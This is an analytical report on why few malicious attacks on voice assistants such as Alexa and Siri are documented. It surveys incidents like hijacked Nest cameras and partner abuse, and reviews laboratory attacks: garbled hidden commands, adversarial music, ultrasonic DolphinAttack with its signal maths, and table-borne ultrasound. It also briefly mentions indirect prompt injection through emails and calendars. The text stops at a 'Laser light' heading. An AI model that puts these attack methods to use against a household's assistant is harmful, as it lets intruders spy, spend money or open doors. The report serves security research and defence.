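# Why documented malicious attacks on voice assistants remain scarce

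## What counts as a malicious attack on a voice assistant

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken requests. Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's assistant are the best known, and they run in smart speakers, phones, watches and cars. People use them to play music, set timers, send messages, buy things and control other home devices, including cameras and door locks. Users usually begin a request with a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", which makes the device start processing speech, and then say what they want in ordinary language.

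A voice assistant's microphone picks up sound from any source. Since 2016 researchers have published many ways to exploit this, using cloned voices, ultrasound and laser light. In *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) list bank transfers, purchases and forged messages asking friends for money among the threats they consider plausible. Yet there are very few publicly documented cases of criminals doing any of this. Explaining why requires a clear definition of "attack", because people use the word for laboratory demonstrations, children's pranks and burglaries alike.

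### One request, from wake word to reply

Suppose that someone near an Amazon Echo speaker says "Alexa, unlock the front door".

According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, an Alexa device compares incoming sound with the acoustic pattern of the wake word, and by default it neither stores audio nor sends any to Amazon's servers until it finds a match. A light then comes on and the device sends the recording to the servers, where a more powerful program checks for the wake word again and ends the stream if the word is missing. Neither check establishes who said the word, or whether anybody in the room did. Amazon's examples of a "false wake" include a person saying "Alexa" on the radio or television. The wake word is also not secret, because customers choose it from a short list.

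Speech recognition comes next and turns the audio into text. The software reduces background noise, extracts features such as frequency and pitch, and uses a trained model to match them to words. Li and colleagues point out that to do this, the software has to even out the differences between one person's speech and another's. The transcript therefore reads "unlock the front door" whether the owner or a burglar spoke. Speaker identification is a separate function that works out whose voice it is by averaging out the words and keeping what is distinctive about the voice. Some voice applications have both functions and some have only one.

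The assistant must then interpret the text. *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) describes how the software maps the words onto an intent (here, to unlock a particular door), decides whether it needs more information, and selects the program that will handle the request. That program may belong to Amazon or to another company.

A voice assistant unlocks a door by sending a message to the lock maker. Amazon's developer documentation describes an "Unlock" directive, with no parameters of its own, that the Alexa service sends to the lock maker's software. Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons* adds that every such request contains an access token, a digital key to the customer's account with the device maker. The token represents the household that linked its accounts and does not identify the person who spoke. The sample command for the same spoken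 request in Google's *Smart Home LockUnlock Trait Schema* is about as bare, with one setting for the lock and one token for a follow-up message.

The lock maker's software reports that the door is now unlocked, and the assistant says so aloud. This reply and the light on the device are both part of the feedback, meaning whatever tells the household that a command went through. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* also mentions a short tone that customers can switch on, and a history in which the account holder can replay recordings.

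An assistant could check the speaker's identity at several points along this path. Apple does so twice on personal devices such as the iPhone. Its software first compares the trigger phrase with the enrolled user's voice to decide quickly whether the device should keep listening. It then repeats the comparison on the whole request, which is more reliable because there is more audio. Apple presents this as a way to reduce false triggers by people other than the owner.

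Shared speakers in the home work differently. Amazon describes its voice ID as a way for Alexa to call users by name and personalise what they get. Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices* describes a similar purpose. A guest whose voice matches no enrolled user's still gets music, from the account of the first person who enrolled.

A gate is an extra check just before the assistant acts, such as a PIN, a spoken confirmation or an unlocked phone. Alexa's voice unlocking is off until the customer enables it, and the lock maker Schlage (2023) describes a four-digit PIN that the speaker must then say aloud. Edu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that assistants had no way of authenticating a user beyond the wake word. That is now too sweeping for door locks, but it remains a fair description of requests that have no gate.

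In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of newer assistants built on language models, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe the more general underlying problem that picking up speech correctly does not establish where the sound came from, whether the speaker was addressing the assistant, or whether the speaker has authority to instruct it.

### How an attacker's command gets in

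A delivery channel is the physical or digital route by which an attacker's command reaches the assistant. The simplest is speech, which anyone in the room or near an open window can use. An attacker can hijack a loudspeaker near the device, such as one in a television or phone, and Edu and colleagues note that a broadcast could reach many homes at once. Commands can also travel as inaudible sound. *SUAD* (2025) considers an attacker who hides a small device under a table and sends ultrasound through the tabletop to the victim's phone. A laser beam whose brightness varies in the right way makes a microphone produce a signal as if someone had spoken. Finally, an attacker may hide instructions in content the assistant reads, such as the emails, calendars and shared attachments that Alexa can now draw on, in the hope that the assistant follows them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

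### Where the line falls

In this report, a command attack means getting a voice assistant to carry out a request that its owner did not make and would not want. "Owner" includes everyone who lives with the device and uses it with the others' agreement, because the account holder may be the attacker. An attack is malicious if someone carries it out on purpose and against the owner's interests, for example to steal, spy, frighten or break in. A researcher who uses a laser to send commands to a smart speaker in a laboratory, to show that such an attack is possible, is not acting maliciously.

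Four examples put pressure on these definitions.

Burger King ran a television advert that prompted Google's speakers to read out information about its hamburger from Wikipedia. This was a command attack, because the advertiser wanted the speakers to respond and their owners had not asked for it. Whether it was malicious is debatable, since the company wanted publicity and took nothing from households except a moment's attention and the use of their speakers. It falls outside the definition used here, but it is good evidence that one broadcast can trigger devices in many homes. Under a looser definition, the record would include an attack on a whole television audience. If an actor in a drama merely says "Alexa" and a speaker lights up, there is no attacker, and the event is an accidental activation.

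Edu and colleagues cite a child who placed an order worth about $300 on her mother's account. The mother lost money, and the assistant carried out a request she would have refused, but on any ordinary view the child did not act with malice. Cases like this are relevant to how easily an unauthorised voice can spend money, but they are not evidence about criminals.

An abusive partner who misuses the account password is acting maliciously, but this report classes the case as account abuse rather than a command attack, because the partner gets in through the password check and not by speaking to the device. Better voice matching would not prevent it. Anyone who signs in as the account holder can replay the household's recordings and change its settings. Amazon says that Drop In, its two-way intercom feature, is off by default and works only for contacts the user has approved, but the software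 treats anyone with the password as that user. If the same partner stands in the hallway and tells the speaker to unlock the door against the other's wishes, that is a malicious command attack.

A would-be burglar who shouts "Alexa, unlock the front door" through a window fits every part of the definition. But a bystander can seldom tell a burglar from a teenager doing it for a laugh, and the motive may become clear only if somebody catches the person. The attempt will often fail because the customer never enabled voice unlocking or the stranger does not know the PIN. Attempts count here if they are labeled as attempts.

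An attack counts as documented if an identifiable source has publicly reported approximately when and where it took place, what the attacker did and what happened, in enough detail to check. The source can be a court file, a police statement, a company's disclosure or a news report with a traceable victim. The account does not have to be proven. Atherton and McGregor (2026) likewise state in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database, a public collection of harms involving AI, records publicly documented allegations and does not rule on every factual claim.

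Existing catalogues define incidents differently, so their counts cannot be compared directly. Atherton and McGregor's definition includes alleged "near harm", which could cover a stranger's attempt to open a lock that failed at the PIN. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reserves "incident" for harm that occurred and uses "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to it, so the same failed attempt would presumably be a hazard. A warning that laser commands might open garage doors would not be an incident under either definition. The AI Incident Database has a separate class for it, the "issue", which is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or been detected.

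Demonstrations cause the largest discrepancies. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. According to MITRE (2024), the catalogue's case studies draw on real-world attacks or on realistic red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Including the exercises is sensible for people building defences, but counting them as crimes would badly overstate what criminals do. MITRE (2026) has since added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones.

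The rest of this report focuses on malicious command attacks, completed or attempted, that someone directed at another person's assistant outside a research exercise and that an identifiable source has documented. Accidental activations, children's orders, adverts and account abuse appear only as comparisons.

"Scarce" here describes the number of documented attacks, not the number that take place. Documented attacks are scarce relative to the number of devices and the number of published attack methods. Edu and colleagues quoted a survey estimating that more than 50 million Echo devices had been sold in the United States by about 2019. One attack for every 100,000 of those devices would make at least 500 cases, so a worldwide record of a few dozen would still be scarce by that measure.

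### Three explanations and what each predicts

A short formula helps to keep the possible causes apart. Let *A* be the number of attempted attacks, *s* the share that succeed, and *r* the reporting probability, which is the chance that an attack is noticed, recognised as an attack and put on public record. The expected number of documented successful attacks is then

*D* = *A* × *s* × *r*.

Different combinations of attempts, success rate and publicity can produce the same *D*. To take some invented figures, *D* is 5 if there are ten attempts, half succeed and all the successes become public. It is also 5 if there are 1,000 attempts and only 0.5% succeed, with all the successes again becoming public, or if half of the 1,000 succeed but only 1% of the successes become public. A short list of cases is therefore not enough to tell which factor is small.

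The first possibility is that **such attacks are not profitable**, so *A* is small, because criminals who could carry them out have easier ways to make money. If so, laboratory attacks should work on ordinary products, and even actions without a gate should attract few criminals. Few homes would be viable targets, meaning homes where the attack works and yields more than it costs. An attacker who must approach each home separately bears the full cost every time, whereas the cost of a scalable attack grows much more slowly than the number of victims. The cases that did surface would tend to have motives other than money, such as a grudge or a wish to control someone. Attempts should increase if a cheap way to reach many assistants at once appears, or if assistants gain control over more valuable things.

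If instead **the attacks are blocked**, *s* is small. Gates should hold up when independent testers try them on products people own, and companies' logs should contain failed attempts, such as wrong PINs, rejected voices and requests that stopped at a confirmation. Successful attacks should cluster on older devices and on actions without a gate, and should become rarer after a company closes a hole. Edu and colleagues reported that Amazon and Google had already worked out how to filter out background media, and a change like that should produce a measurable drop in successful attacks played through background media.

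The remaining possibility is that nobody sees the attacks, or nobody reports them, and *r* is small. A family may miss the spoken reply or mistake a strange order for a malfunction. The police may record a burglary without asking how the door was opened. If this explanation is right, testers should find that commands can go through with little feedback, and people who examine logs closely should find commands that nobody in the household gave. Crime statistics should have no category that would make these attacks noticeable. This explanation needs more positive evidence than the others, because an empty record is also what we would expect if there were no attacks.

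The three factors affect one another, which complicates the test. A good gate lowers the expected gain, so a criminal who knows about it may never try, and *A* can be low because of a safeguard. But if criminals also ignore actions that have no gate, safeguards cannot be the whole reason. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because an attack that victims rarely notice is safer for the attacker and so more attractive. If such an attack were also profitable, attempts should multiply until some came to light in another way, through an arrest, a seized device or an advertisement for the tools.

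## Case reports: the incidents on public record

Press, police and court reports up to October 2026 appear to contain only one incident that clearly fits the definition of a malicious command attack. Around January 2019, a stranger took over a security camera in Fort Worth, Texas, and used its loudspeaker to tell the residents' Alexa to play a song. Other incidents meet all but one part of the definition because, for example, the culprit was a friend or controlled the devices through an account without speaking to an assistant. The table has ten entries, some of which cover a series of similar events.

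| When and where | Who | Way in | Command to an assistant | Apparent motive | Gain | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Missouri | Neighbour, in front of the owner | Shout from outside to an iPad | "Hey Siri, unlock the front door" | To borrow flour | Entry, no theft | Owner heard it and posted on Reddit |
| December 2018, Texas | Stranger | Camera loudspeaker | None reported | To frighten | None reported | Parents heard a voice |
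| January 2019, California | Stranger | Camera loudspeaker | None reported | Hoax | None reported | Family heard a fake missile alert |
| January 2019, Illinois | Stranger | Camera and thermostat account | None reported | Racist harassment | None reported | Parents heard a voice |
| About January 2019, Fort Worth, Texas | Stranger | Camera loudspeaker near an Alexa device | "Alexa, play 'Despacito'" | Harassment | None reported | Couple heard a voice |
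| September 2019, Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Stranger | Camera and thermostat account | None reported | Harassment | None reported | Couple heard a voice |
| About October 2019, Lincolnshire, England | Former partner with agreed access | Alexa app | None: she spoke through the speaker | Jealousy | None | New girlfriend heard a voice; court case |
| Late 2019, several US states | Hosts and followers of a livestream | Camera loudspeakers | None reported | Entertainment | An audience | Families heard voices; a reporter joined the hosts' chat server |
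| By December 2020, United States | Hoax emergency callers | Camera and speaker accounts | None reported | Harassment | None reported | Police came to the homes |
| 2023 or later, London | Phone thief | Stolen iPhone | None reported | Money | About £600 | Owner lost his phone |

A single reliable report can establish that something happens but not how often, because nobody knows how many similar events went unnoticed or unreported, and news editors prefer strange stories to ordinary ones. The number of articles does not show how common such events are either. Several outlets covered the Fort Worth case, for example, but all of them relied on the same couple's account.

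In eight of the ten entries, the people affected learned of the intrusion because they heard a voice. The exceptions are the London theft, whose victim already knew his phone was gone, and the hoax emergency calls, which brought police to the door. An Echo's voice recording also helped police in Gloucester, Massachusetts, identify a young burglar, according to *Child Burglar Identified From Amazon Alexa Voice Recording* (2017).

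The short list of incidents is less reassuring than it looks, because intruders who want to frighten people have to make themselves heard, while those who want to steal or eavesdrop have good reason to keep quiet. In the formula, *r* is high for a man who shouts obscenities through a camera and may be very low for one with an ultrasonic transmitter.

### The neighbour who opened a lock with Siri

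The Missouri case of 2016 looks most like the burglary people imagine. Marcus, a 31-year-old who asked Forbes to leave out his surname, had spent thousands of dollars on equipment for HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices. According to Sophos News' *Siri opens "smart" lock to let neighbor walk into a locked house*, he bought 30 light bulbs, two thermostats and an August lock that opened when his phone came near. An iPad Pro in the living room was the hub, so he could run the house by talking to Siri. He showed the setup to his neighbour, who shared his interest in gadgets.

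About a month later, Marcus was pulling out of his driveway when the neighbour ran up and asked to borrow some flour. Marcus stopped to go back inside, but the neighbour said he would let himself in, walked to the front door and shouted the command. The iPad in the living room picked it up and the door unlocked.

Marcus had not asked for the door to open, and he said he was stunned, so this was a command attack in the sense used here. It was not malicious, because the neighbour wanted flour and acted openly, with the owner a few steps away.

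The iPad had no passcode, and Apple responded by recommending that all users set one. Marcus refused because having to walk over and type a code would defeat the purpose of a voice-controlled home, and he removed the smart lock instead. Amazon was more cautious. At the time, Alexa could lock a door and report whether it was locked, but could not unlock it. The attack succeeded in a home where the owner had left an available gate off, which fits the view that gates stop most attempts. But we cannot tell from one household how many other owners made the same choice.

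The neighbour also knew that the lock, the iPad and Siri worked together, which a passing burglar would not have known. The story became public only because he did the trick in front of Marcus. Marcus worked ten-hour days, and if the neighbour had tried it while Marcus was at work, he might have found out only by checking the record in the lock's app.

### The stranger who asked Alexa for a song

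Audrey and Hunter Coleman were in bed in their Fort Worth apartment when they heard a man's voice say "Alexa, play 'Despacito'". They thought someone had broken in. Hunter Coleman ran to the living room and found nobody there, but the Nest security camera facing the front door was lit up red, and the voice was coming from it. Hunter Coleman told WFAA, a Texas television station, that the man then swore at him, called him names and told him to stop looking at the camera.

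The date has to be inferred from press reports. Audrey Coleman told WFAA that the incident happened three weeks earlier, and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution placed it "last month". WFAA also mentioned earlier victims in Long Island, Houston and Seattle. SDM's *Weak Passwords Bring Trouble for Google Nest Users* (2019) reports that a family in Auburn, near Seattle, went public about a Nest intrusion on 22 January 2019. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Nest was warning its customers about the problem by early February. If WFAA had the Auburn family in mind, the Colemans' incident most likely happened in January 2019, give or take a few weeks.

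The intruder spoke to Alexa through the Colemans' Nest camera, without breaking into Alexa itself. The Colemans said that someone had obtained their password, and Nest blamed passwords exposed in breaches of other websites and the lack of a second login step. The password gave the intruder access to the camera, including its loudspeaker. The Alexa device was made by a different company and tied to a different account, but it was within earshot and responded to the intruder's voice as it would to any other in the room.

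Neither WFAA nor The Atlanta Journal-Constitution mentions whether the song played, so the attempt may have failed. The incident counts either way, because the motive was plainly hostile and there are named victims, a place, an approximate date and a description of what the intruder did. Audacy's *Someone Hacked Into A Fort Worth Couples Security Camera* described swearing through a hijacked camera as common and talking to Alexa as "a little different and new".

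The intruder asked for a pop song before turning to insults, though he could have tried to buy something, place a call or open a lock. He seems to have wanted a reaction from the couple, but one person's choice is limited evidence of what attackers want.

### Hijacked loudspeakers and no command

The Colemans' case was one of a wave of similar incidents. In the others, intruders could speak through a loudspeaker in a stranger's home but did not address a voice assistant.

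In December 2018 the parents of a four-month-old boy in Texas heard a man swearing through a Nest camera. He ordered them to turn off the light and threatened to kidnap the baby, according to ABC7's *Baby-monitor hack leads to kidnap scare for Texas couple* (2018). A month later a family in California heard their camera announce that North Korean missiles were on the way, according to Paganini's *Hacker threatened a family using a Nest Camera* (2019). In Illinois, Arjun Sud found that an intruder was talking to his small child, and according to NDTV, the man also swore at Sud and his wife. The Washington Times attributed the Nest intrusions to credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords leaked from one service on many others.

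The Wisconsin case contrasts most clearly with the one in Fort Worth. Samantha and Lamont Westmoreland of Milwaukee had installed a Nest camera, doorbell and thermostat in 2018. FOX6 Milwaukee's *'Felt so violated:' Milwaukee couple warns hackers are outsmarting smart homes* reports that on 17 September 2019 a voice began talking to them through their kitchen camera and the thermostat climbed above 90 degrees Fahrenheit. Loud music also played. Hearn's *A hacker terrorized this family through their smart camera and thermostat* reports that when Samantha Westmoreland turned the temperature down, it went straight back up.

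Nobody reported a spoken command, and the intruder didn't need one. Anyone signed in to the account can change the thermostat remotely from an app, without going through a speaker that might reject the command. A second login step would probably have kept the intruder out, since Google said that such a step prevents nearly all intrusions of this kind.

By the end of 2019, the hosts of a podcast called NulledCast were taking over Ring and Nest cameras and harassing the owners live on Discord, a chat platform, according to the technology news site Motherboard. Software shared on their forum tried leaked email addresses and passwords to break into Ring cameras in large numbers. In one episode, the hosts set off a siren in a Florida home and shouted racist comments at the family. SiliconANGLE's *Ring cameras hacked for video livestream trolling* (2019) noted that the hackers wanted an audience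 rather than a profit. Around the same time, an intruder in Texas used a Ring camera to demand a ransom in bitcoin, though not necessarily as part of the show.

NulledCast is better evidence than most of this record because it comes from the attackers' side. A reporter gained access to the server where about 200 members and hosts talked, and the hosts broadcast what they did. Motherboard's account mentions no commands to an assistant, and underreporting by victims cannot easily explain that absence. If giving commands to a family's Alexa had been a popular trick, the attackers would have had every reason to show it off. However, the reporter was writing about cameras and did not set out to catalogue everything said through them.

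Other reports follow the same pattern. In December 2019, a man spoke to a young girl, Alyssa LeMay, through the Ring camera in her Mississippi bedroom, according to the South China Morning Post. The FBI's *Recent Swatting Attacks Targeting Residents With Camera and Voice-Capable Smart Devices*, a public notice from December 2020, describes people who used stolen email passwords to log in to household devices, then reported a fake crime at the address, a practice known as swatting. They watched the live stream as police arrived and spoke to the officers through the device. Although the title mentions "voice-capable" devices, the attackers again got in with a stolen login.

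These intruders could already watch a home and speak into it, so an assistant would have added little to most of what they wanted. This supports the explanation that command attacks are not worthwhile, at least for people who get in through an account. It does not show what an attacker who wanted goods or money would do.

### Stolen phones

Default settings can help a thief use the voice assistant on a stolen phone. Pen Test Partners, a British security-testing company, points out that an iPhone answers Siri requests from the lock screen unless its owner changes the setting, and that it also previews incoming messages there. Its staff demonstrated the risk on phones they controlled, so this is not a report of a crime.

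The reported thefts follow a different pattern. A technology executive in London was ordering a taxi when a mugger grabbed his iPhone 15 Pro, according to AppleInsider's *Crime Blotter*. The thief spent about £600 on gambling apps and Uber credits, changed the victim's email password and later taunted him by name through his Ring camera. The report does not mention Siri. A phone snatched in mid-use is probably unlocked, and its apps are a far more direct way to money than a voice request.

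AppleInsider regularly collects Apple-related crime stories, so a lock-screen case would likely appear there. Its one crime story centered on Siri is *Man accused of using Siri in cop car to set up alibi*. Police in Troy, Michigan, said that a man under arrest for identity theft gave his iPhone voice commands from the back of a patrol car. He was using his own phone, so there was no attack on its owner.

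### Partners and former partners

The best-documented misuse of smart-home devices comes from people who know the victim and have, or once had, legitimate access. Phillipa Copleston-Warren, a Londoner, had permission to use the Alexa system and security cameras in her former boyfriend's house in Lincolnshire, 100 miles away, to check on her dog. Through the cameras she saw his new girlfriend there. According to BBC News, prosecutors told the court in August 2021 that she used an app to tell the woman through the Echo speaker to get out, then switched the bedside lamp on and off. She later posted a naked picture of the man on Facebook.

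In October 2021 a judge gave her a three-month prison sentence, suspended for a year, and a seven-year restraining order. She had admitted disclosing private sexual images with intent to cause distress, according to BBC News' *Amazon Alexa*. The speaker featured in the evidence and headlines but not in the charge. The case counts as account abuse under the definitions used here, because she spoke through the device to a person and gave no command to Alexa.

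Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues looked for such cases systematically in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023). Between June 2022 and April 2023, they interviewed 20 people recruited through eight American organisations that support victims of partner violence. Seventeen were advocates who had helped victims, and three had experienced the abuse themselves. Together they described 39 instances, each defined as one victim, one device and one type of abuse.

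Cameras and trackers came up most often, with hidden tracking devices mentioned in 14 interviews, hidden cameras in 13 and cameras the victim knew about in 11. In seven interviews, people described abusers who disturbed the home through thermostats, lights, televisions, speakers or baby monitors. In three, they mentioned abusers who monitored the victim's data on devices such as a smart speaker or router. One abuser used a smart speaker to find out when the victim would be at the grocery store and confronted her there. Another victim discovered that her partner's account was connected to her smart speaker when his contacts appeared on its display.

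Participants also explained why proof is hard to find. One advocate described a woman whose thermostat kept changing and who was sure her partner was doing it: "Does she have proof that it was him? No." Most devices do not record which user did what, and an abuser who shares the account can delete any records. In about half of the interviews, participants recalled victims who had found the abuse by accident, for instance when a hidden camera's low-battery light came on.

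The sample is small, and most of the accounts are second-hand. The participants were mainly White women in the Midwest, and the researchers warn against treating their counts as frequencies. The study supports the claim that this abuse takes many forms and often goes unproven, but it doesn't estimate a rate for the population.

In a second paper, *Abuse Vectors*, the same group (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) searched the web for such incidents because no formal archive of them exists. In October 2021 they ran 25,000 Google searches, such as "spy on wife using camera", and collected 70,399 distinct pages. After a classifier discarded the obviously irrelevant pages, the researchers examined 320 of the rest by hand and judged 162 relevant.

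Those pages mentioned 32 types of device that people can use for surveillance or harassment. Intimate partners were by far the most common targets. Fourteen pages warned about Drop In, the Alexa intercom feature, which makes the receiving device answer automatically. The device plays a chime and shows a green light, but a victim may miss both if it is muted or in another room.

The researchers then repeated the exercise on DuckDuckGo to test whether Google had skewed the results. The 56 new pages they read contained only one method they had not already seen, which uses a spoken command. An abuser can tell a smart speaker to call his phone, then answer and leave the line open, which turns the speaker into a live microphone in the room. Doing this against the wishes of someone who lives there would be a malicious command attack, and it requires no laser, ultrasound or stolen password. But the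 page only explains the method and does not report that anyone has used it. The study counted plausible methods alongside real anecdotes and did not verify either, so its totals describe what people discuss online.

Research on partner abuse therefore fits two of the explanations. The motives are control, jealousy and revenge, as one would expect if attacks on assistants earned little money. Victims also struggle to identify what happened and seldom have anywhere to report it, which suggests that attacks are unlikely to be reported. This second point applies mainly to abusers who share a home or an account with the victim. It is weaker evidence about strangers, who leave different traces and usually cannot delete the records.

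Security specialists have been slow to plan for attackers of this sort. Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) argue in *Threat Me Right* that existing methods for predicting threats focus on technical systems and are less suited to harm between people. They propose their own method, using smart speakers as the test case.

### Warnings without cases and statements of absence

In March 2026 Russian news sites warned that criminals were hacking smart speakers. If true, these would be the first reported attacks of this kind carried out as a criminal trade. One of the sites, mstrok.ru, stated as fact that fraudsters had begun breaking into speakers and voice assistants to spy on their users. Its only source was a Telegram channel, and it named no victim, place or date.

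Nakanune.ru's *Дом под прицелом* ("Home in the crosshairs") drew on a better source, RIA Novosti's quotes from Vladimir Dashchenko of the security company Kaspersky. He described what an attacker could do after taking over the owner's account, for example through a phishing link, but he named no case either. Both articles sensibly tell owners to watch for a speaker that acts without a request, but an accidental activation looks the same, so worried owners could easily make false reports. The articles are evidence of concern, but neither meets the standard for a documented attack.

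Researchers who invented some of the attacks have said that they know of no criminal use. In May 2018 Nicholas Carlini, who had hidden commands in speech and music at the University of California, Berkeley, said that nobody had yet reported such an attack. He added that it was possible that "malicious people already employ people to do what I do", according to The Next Web's *Voice assistants could be fooled by commands you can't even hear* (2018). Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), who developed the laser method, wrote on their *Light Commands* website that they had seen no sign of malicious use so far.

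Both statements are honest but narrow. Each covers a method that is hard to notice. A laser makes no sound, and people who play one of Carlini's recordings hear only the speech or music that hides the command, so victims could easily have missed an attack and had nothing to report. Both statements also predate the years in which voice assistants have gained control over more of people's accounts and homes.

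In a July 2026 review, *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?*, the technology journalist Joel Loynds (2026) judged that the number of publicly documented real-world attacks on Alexa devices had remained "relatively limited" since their launch in 2014. He knew of no widely known, unpatched flaw that would let a remote attacker take over a current device. His examples are mostly demonstrations by security researchers, who opened up an early Echo in 2017 to turn it into a listening device and in 2019 built a deceptive Alexa app that asked users for their passwords. He also includes a 2018 case in which a household's Alexa device sent a voice message to one of its contacts. Amazon said the device had activated accidentally, mishearing ordinary conversation as its wake word and a request to send a message.

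## Laboratory experiments: the distance, equipment and cost of delivering a command

Researchers have got much further with command attacks than any criminal on the public record. If their methods would work from the street against an ordinary home, something other than difficulty must explain why criminals don't use them, but if the methods need laboratory conditions, the short list of cases is less surprising. The published experiments help to settle this, because most of them state the attacker's distance, the equipment used and the researchers' assumptions about the victim.

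The Fort Worth intruder spoke through a loudspeaker that happened to be near an Alexa device. Researchers have tried to improve on this method by hiding the command from people nearby, sending it from further away, or imitating the owner's voice.

### Garbled speech and doctored music

Speech-recognition software uses only part of the information in a recording. Carlini, Mishra and colleagues exploited this in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016). They reduced a clear recording of a command to the acoustic features that recognisers commonly use, then turned those features back into sound with added noise. This conversion removes much of what a human listener relies on. They adjusted the settings until the software still transcribed the command but a person struggled to understand it. An attacker can do this in advance without knowing how the software works internally.

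The researchers put two phones running Google's voice app about three metres from a pair of loudspeakers in a conference room. They added recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause to the room's background noise of 53 decibels. The commands reached the phones at about 88 decibels, roughly as loud as a food blender, so anyone present would have heard a noise. With the added noise at 73 decibels, the phones correctly interpreted 60% of the garbled commands, compared with 85% of the same commands in ordinary speech. Beyond 3.5 metres, the phones failed to identify any speech.

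The 60% is an average over three phrases, and it overstates the chance that a full attack works. The phones recognised the garbled "OK Google" in 38 of 40 trials, but "turn on airplane mode" in only 18 and "call 911" in 16. An attacker needs the phone to recognise the wake phrase and then the command. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 43% for airplane mode (0.95 × 0.45) and 38% for the emergency call.

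Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack on newer products in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*. They first uploaded ten garbled recordings directly to the commercial transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which each transcribed nine or ten correctly. Then they played the recordings through a loudspeaker from 50 centimetres away. An Amazon Echo accepted two, a Google Home speaker and Microsoft's Cortana one each, and Siri and Samsung's Bixby none. No recogniser correctly transcribed a garbled wake phrase, which had been the easiest part of the attack in 2016.

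Wang and colleagues found the same drop with adversarial examples, which are recordings of ordinary speech or music with small changes that cause software to transcribe something else. All ten recordings made with Devil's Whisper, a 2020 method that hides commands in music, worked on the Google and Microsoft services, but none worked over the air on the five assistants. To check whether the music was drowning out the command, the researchers mixed a plainly spoken command into the same music at the same power, and the software recognised it every time. They suspect that the assistants' audio processing strips out the hidden changes. The most successful method, SMACK, worked with four of ten recordings on Google Home and three on Siri. It alters the rhythm and intonation of a sentence, so it can only produce commands that sound much like the sentence a listener hears. One example turns "typhoon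 is coming" into "an iPhone is coming".

These tests are small, and a poor reproduction of an attack can fail where the original would have worked. Even so, a drop from nine or ten successes to two or fewer is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop supports the explanation that attacks are blocked, although the barrier here seems to be ordinary noise handling and the loss of sound quality in the air rather than a security check.

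### Ultrasound

Ultrasound is sound above 20 kilohertz, the usual upper limit of human hearing. A filter behind the microphone removes frequencies that high, so assistants should not respond to them. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) exploited a flaw in the components that come before the filter.

Microphones and their amplifiers are slightly non-linear, which means that the output contains a small part proportional to the square of the input. For an incoming sound *x*, the output is roughly

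*ax* + *bx*²,

where *a* and *b* are constants. Suppose the attacker transmits *x* = (1 + *m*) cos *ωt*, in which cos *ωt* is an ultrasonic tone and *m* is the recorded command, which varies the tone's strength. Since cos² *ωt* = ½(1 + cos 2*ωt*), the squared part becomes

*bx*² = (*b*/2)(1 + 2*m* + *m*²)(1 + cos 2*ωt*).

The filter removes everything at ultrasonic frequencies and leaves (*b*/2)(1 + 2*m* + *m*²). The constant makes no sound and the *m*² term is a mild distortion. The remaining term, *bm*, is a copy of the command at normal speech frequencies, which the recogniser receives as if somebody had spoken it.

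Zhang and colleagues tried this on seven speech-recognition systems and 16 kinds of device, including iPhones, an Amazon Echo and an Audi car. They started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and interfered with the car's navigation. They assumed an attacker who never touches the victim's device but has studied another of the same model. The attacker either hides a remote-controlled speaker near the victim's desk or home, or walks past with a portable one. The owner must not be using the device at the time.

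Short range is the main weakness. According to the survey *Privacy-preserving and Privacy-attacking Approaches for Speech and Audio* (2023), the longest distance in the DolphinAttack tests was about 175 centimetres. In *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), the attack worked from more than three metres on an Android phone and more than two on an Echo. More power does not help much, because the attacker's loudspeaker is also non-linear and starts to leak an audible version of the command. Sugawara and colleagues describe a 2018 project that reduced the leak by splitting the signal across 61 loudspeakers. It reached 7.62 metres in open space, and they note that windows and other barriers shorten the distance.

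An array of 61 loudspeakers is hard to carry past a house unnoticed, so some newer research focuses on smaller transmitters. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) uses metamaterials, structures engineered to shape sound waves, for this purpose.

A software update can try to recognise commands that arrive through the non-linearity, but it cannot remove the non-linearity itself. *MetaGuardian* (2025), which proposes a defence, notes that changing commercial microphones and fitting external filters both raise practical difficulties. Some devices are resistant without these changes. DolphinAttack, for example, failed on the iPhone 6 Plus, and later researchers traced the phone's resistance to a low-gain amplifier with weak non-linearity. They advise against copying that design because it also makes the phone worse at picking up its owner's voice.

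### Vibration through a table

Ultrasound sent through air needs a clear path to the device. SurfingAttack (2020) avoided this requirement by sending the ultrasound through the tabletop the phone lay on.

A tabletop distorts sound more than air does. In the approximation that *SUAD* uses, the speed of the wave rises with the square root of its frequency, so the parts of a command arrive at different times and the speech smears, especially over longer distances. *SUAD* criticises SurfingAttack for ignoring this. *SUAD*'s own system has six microphones that pick up the sound of the owner putting the phone down. It uses this sound to estimate how far away the phone is and adjusts the command to compensate. It also imitates the owner's voice from about five seconds of recorded speech.

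With these additions, the median activation rate was over 89.8% across six smartphones. A defence from the same project, in which the phone's own speaker emits an ultrasonic signal, stopped more than 98% of inaudible attacks.

These success rates are high, but they apply only once the attacker has got into the room, fixed equipment under the right table and left unseen, and the victim has put an active phone on that table. The method might suit an office or a café better than a stranger's home. Somebody who can plant a transmitter can also plant an ordinary listening device.

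### Laser light

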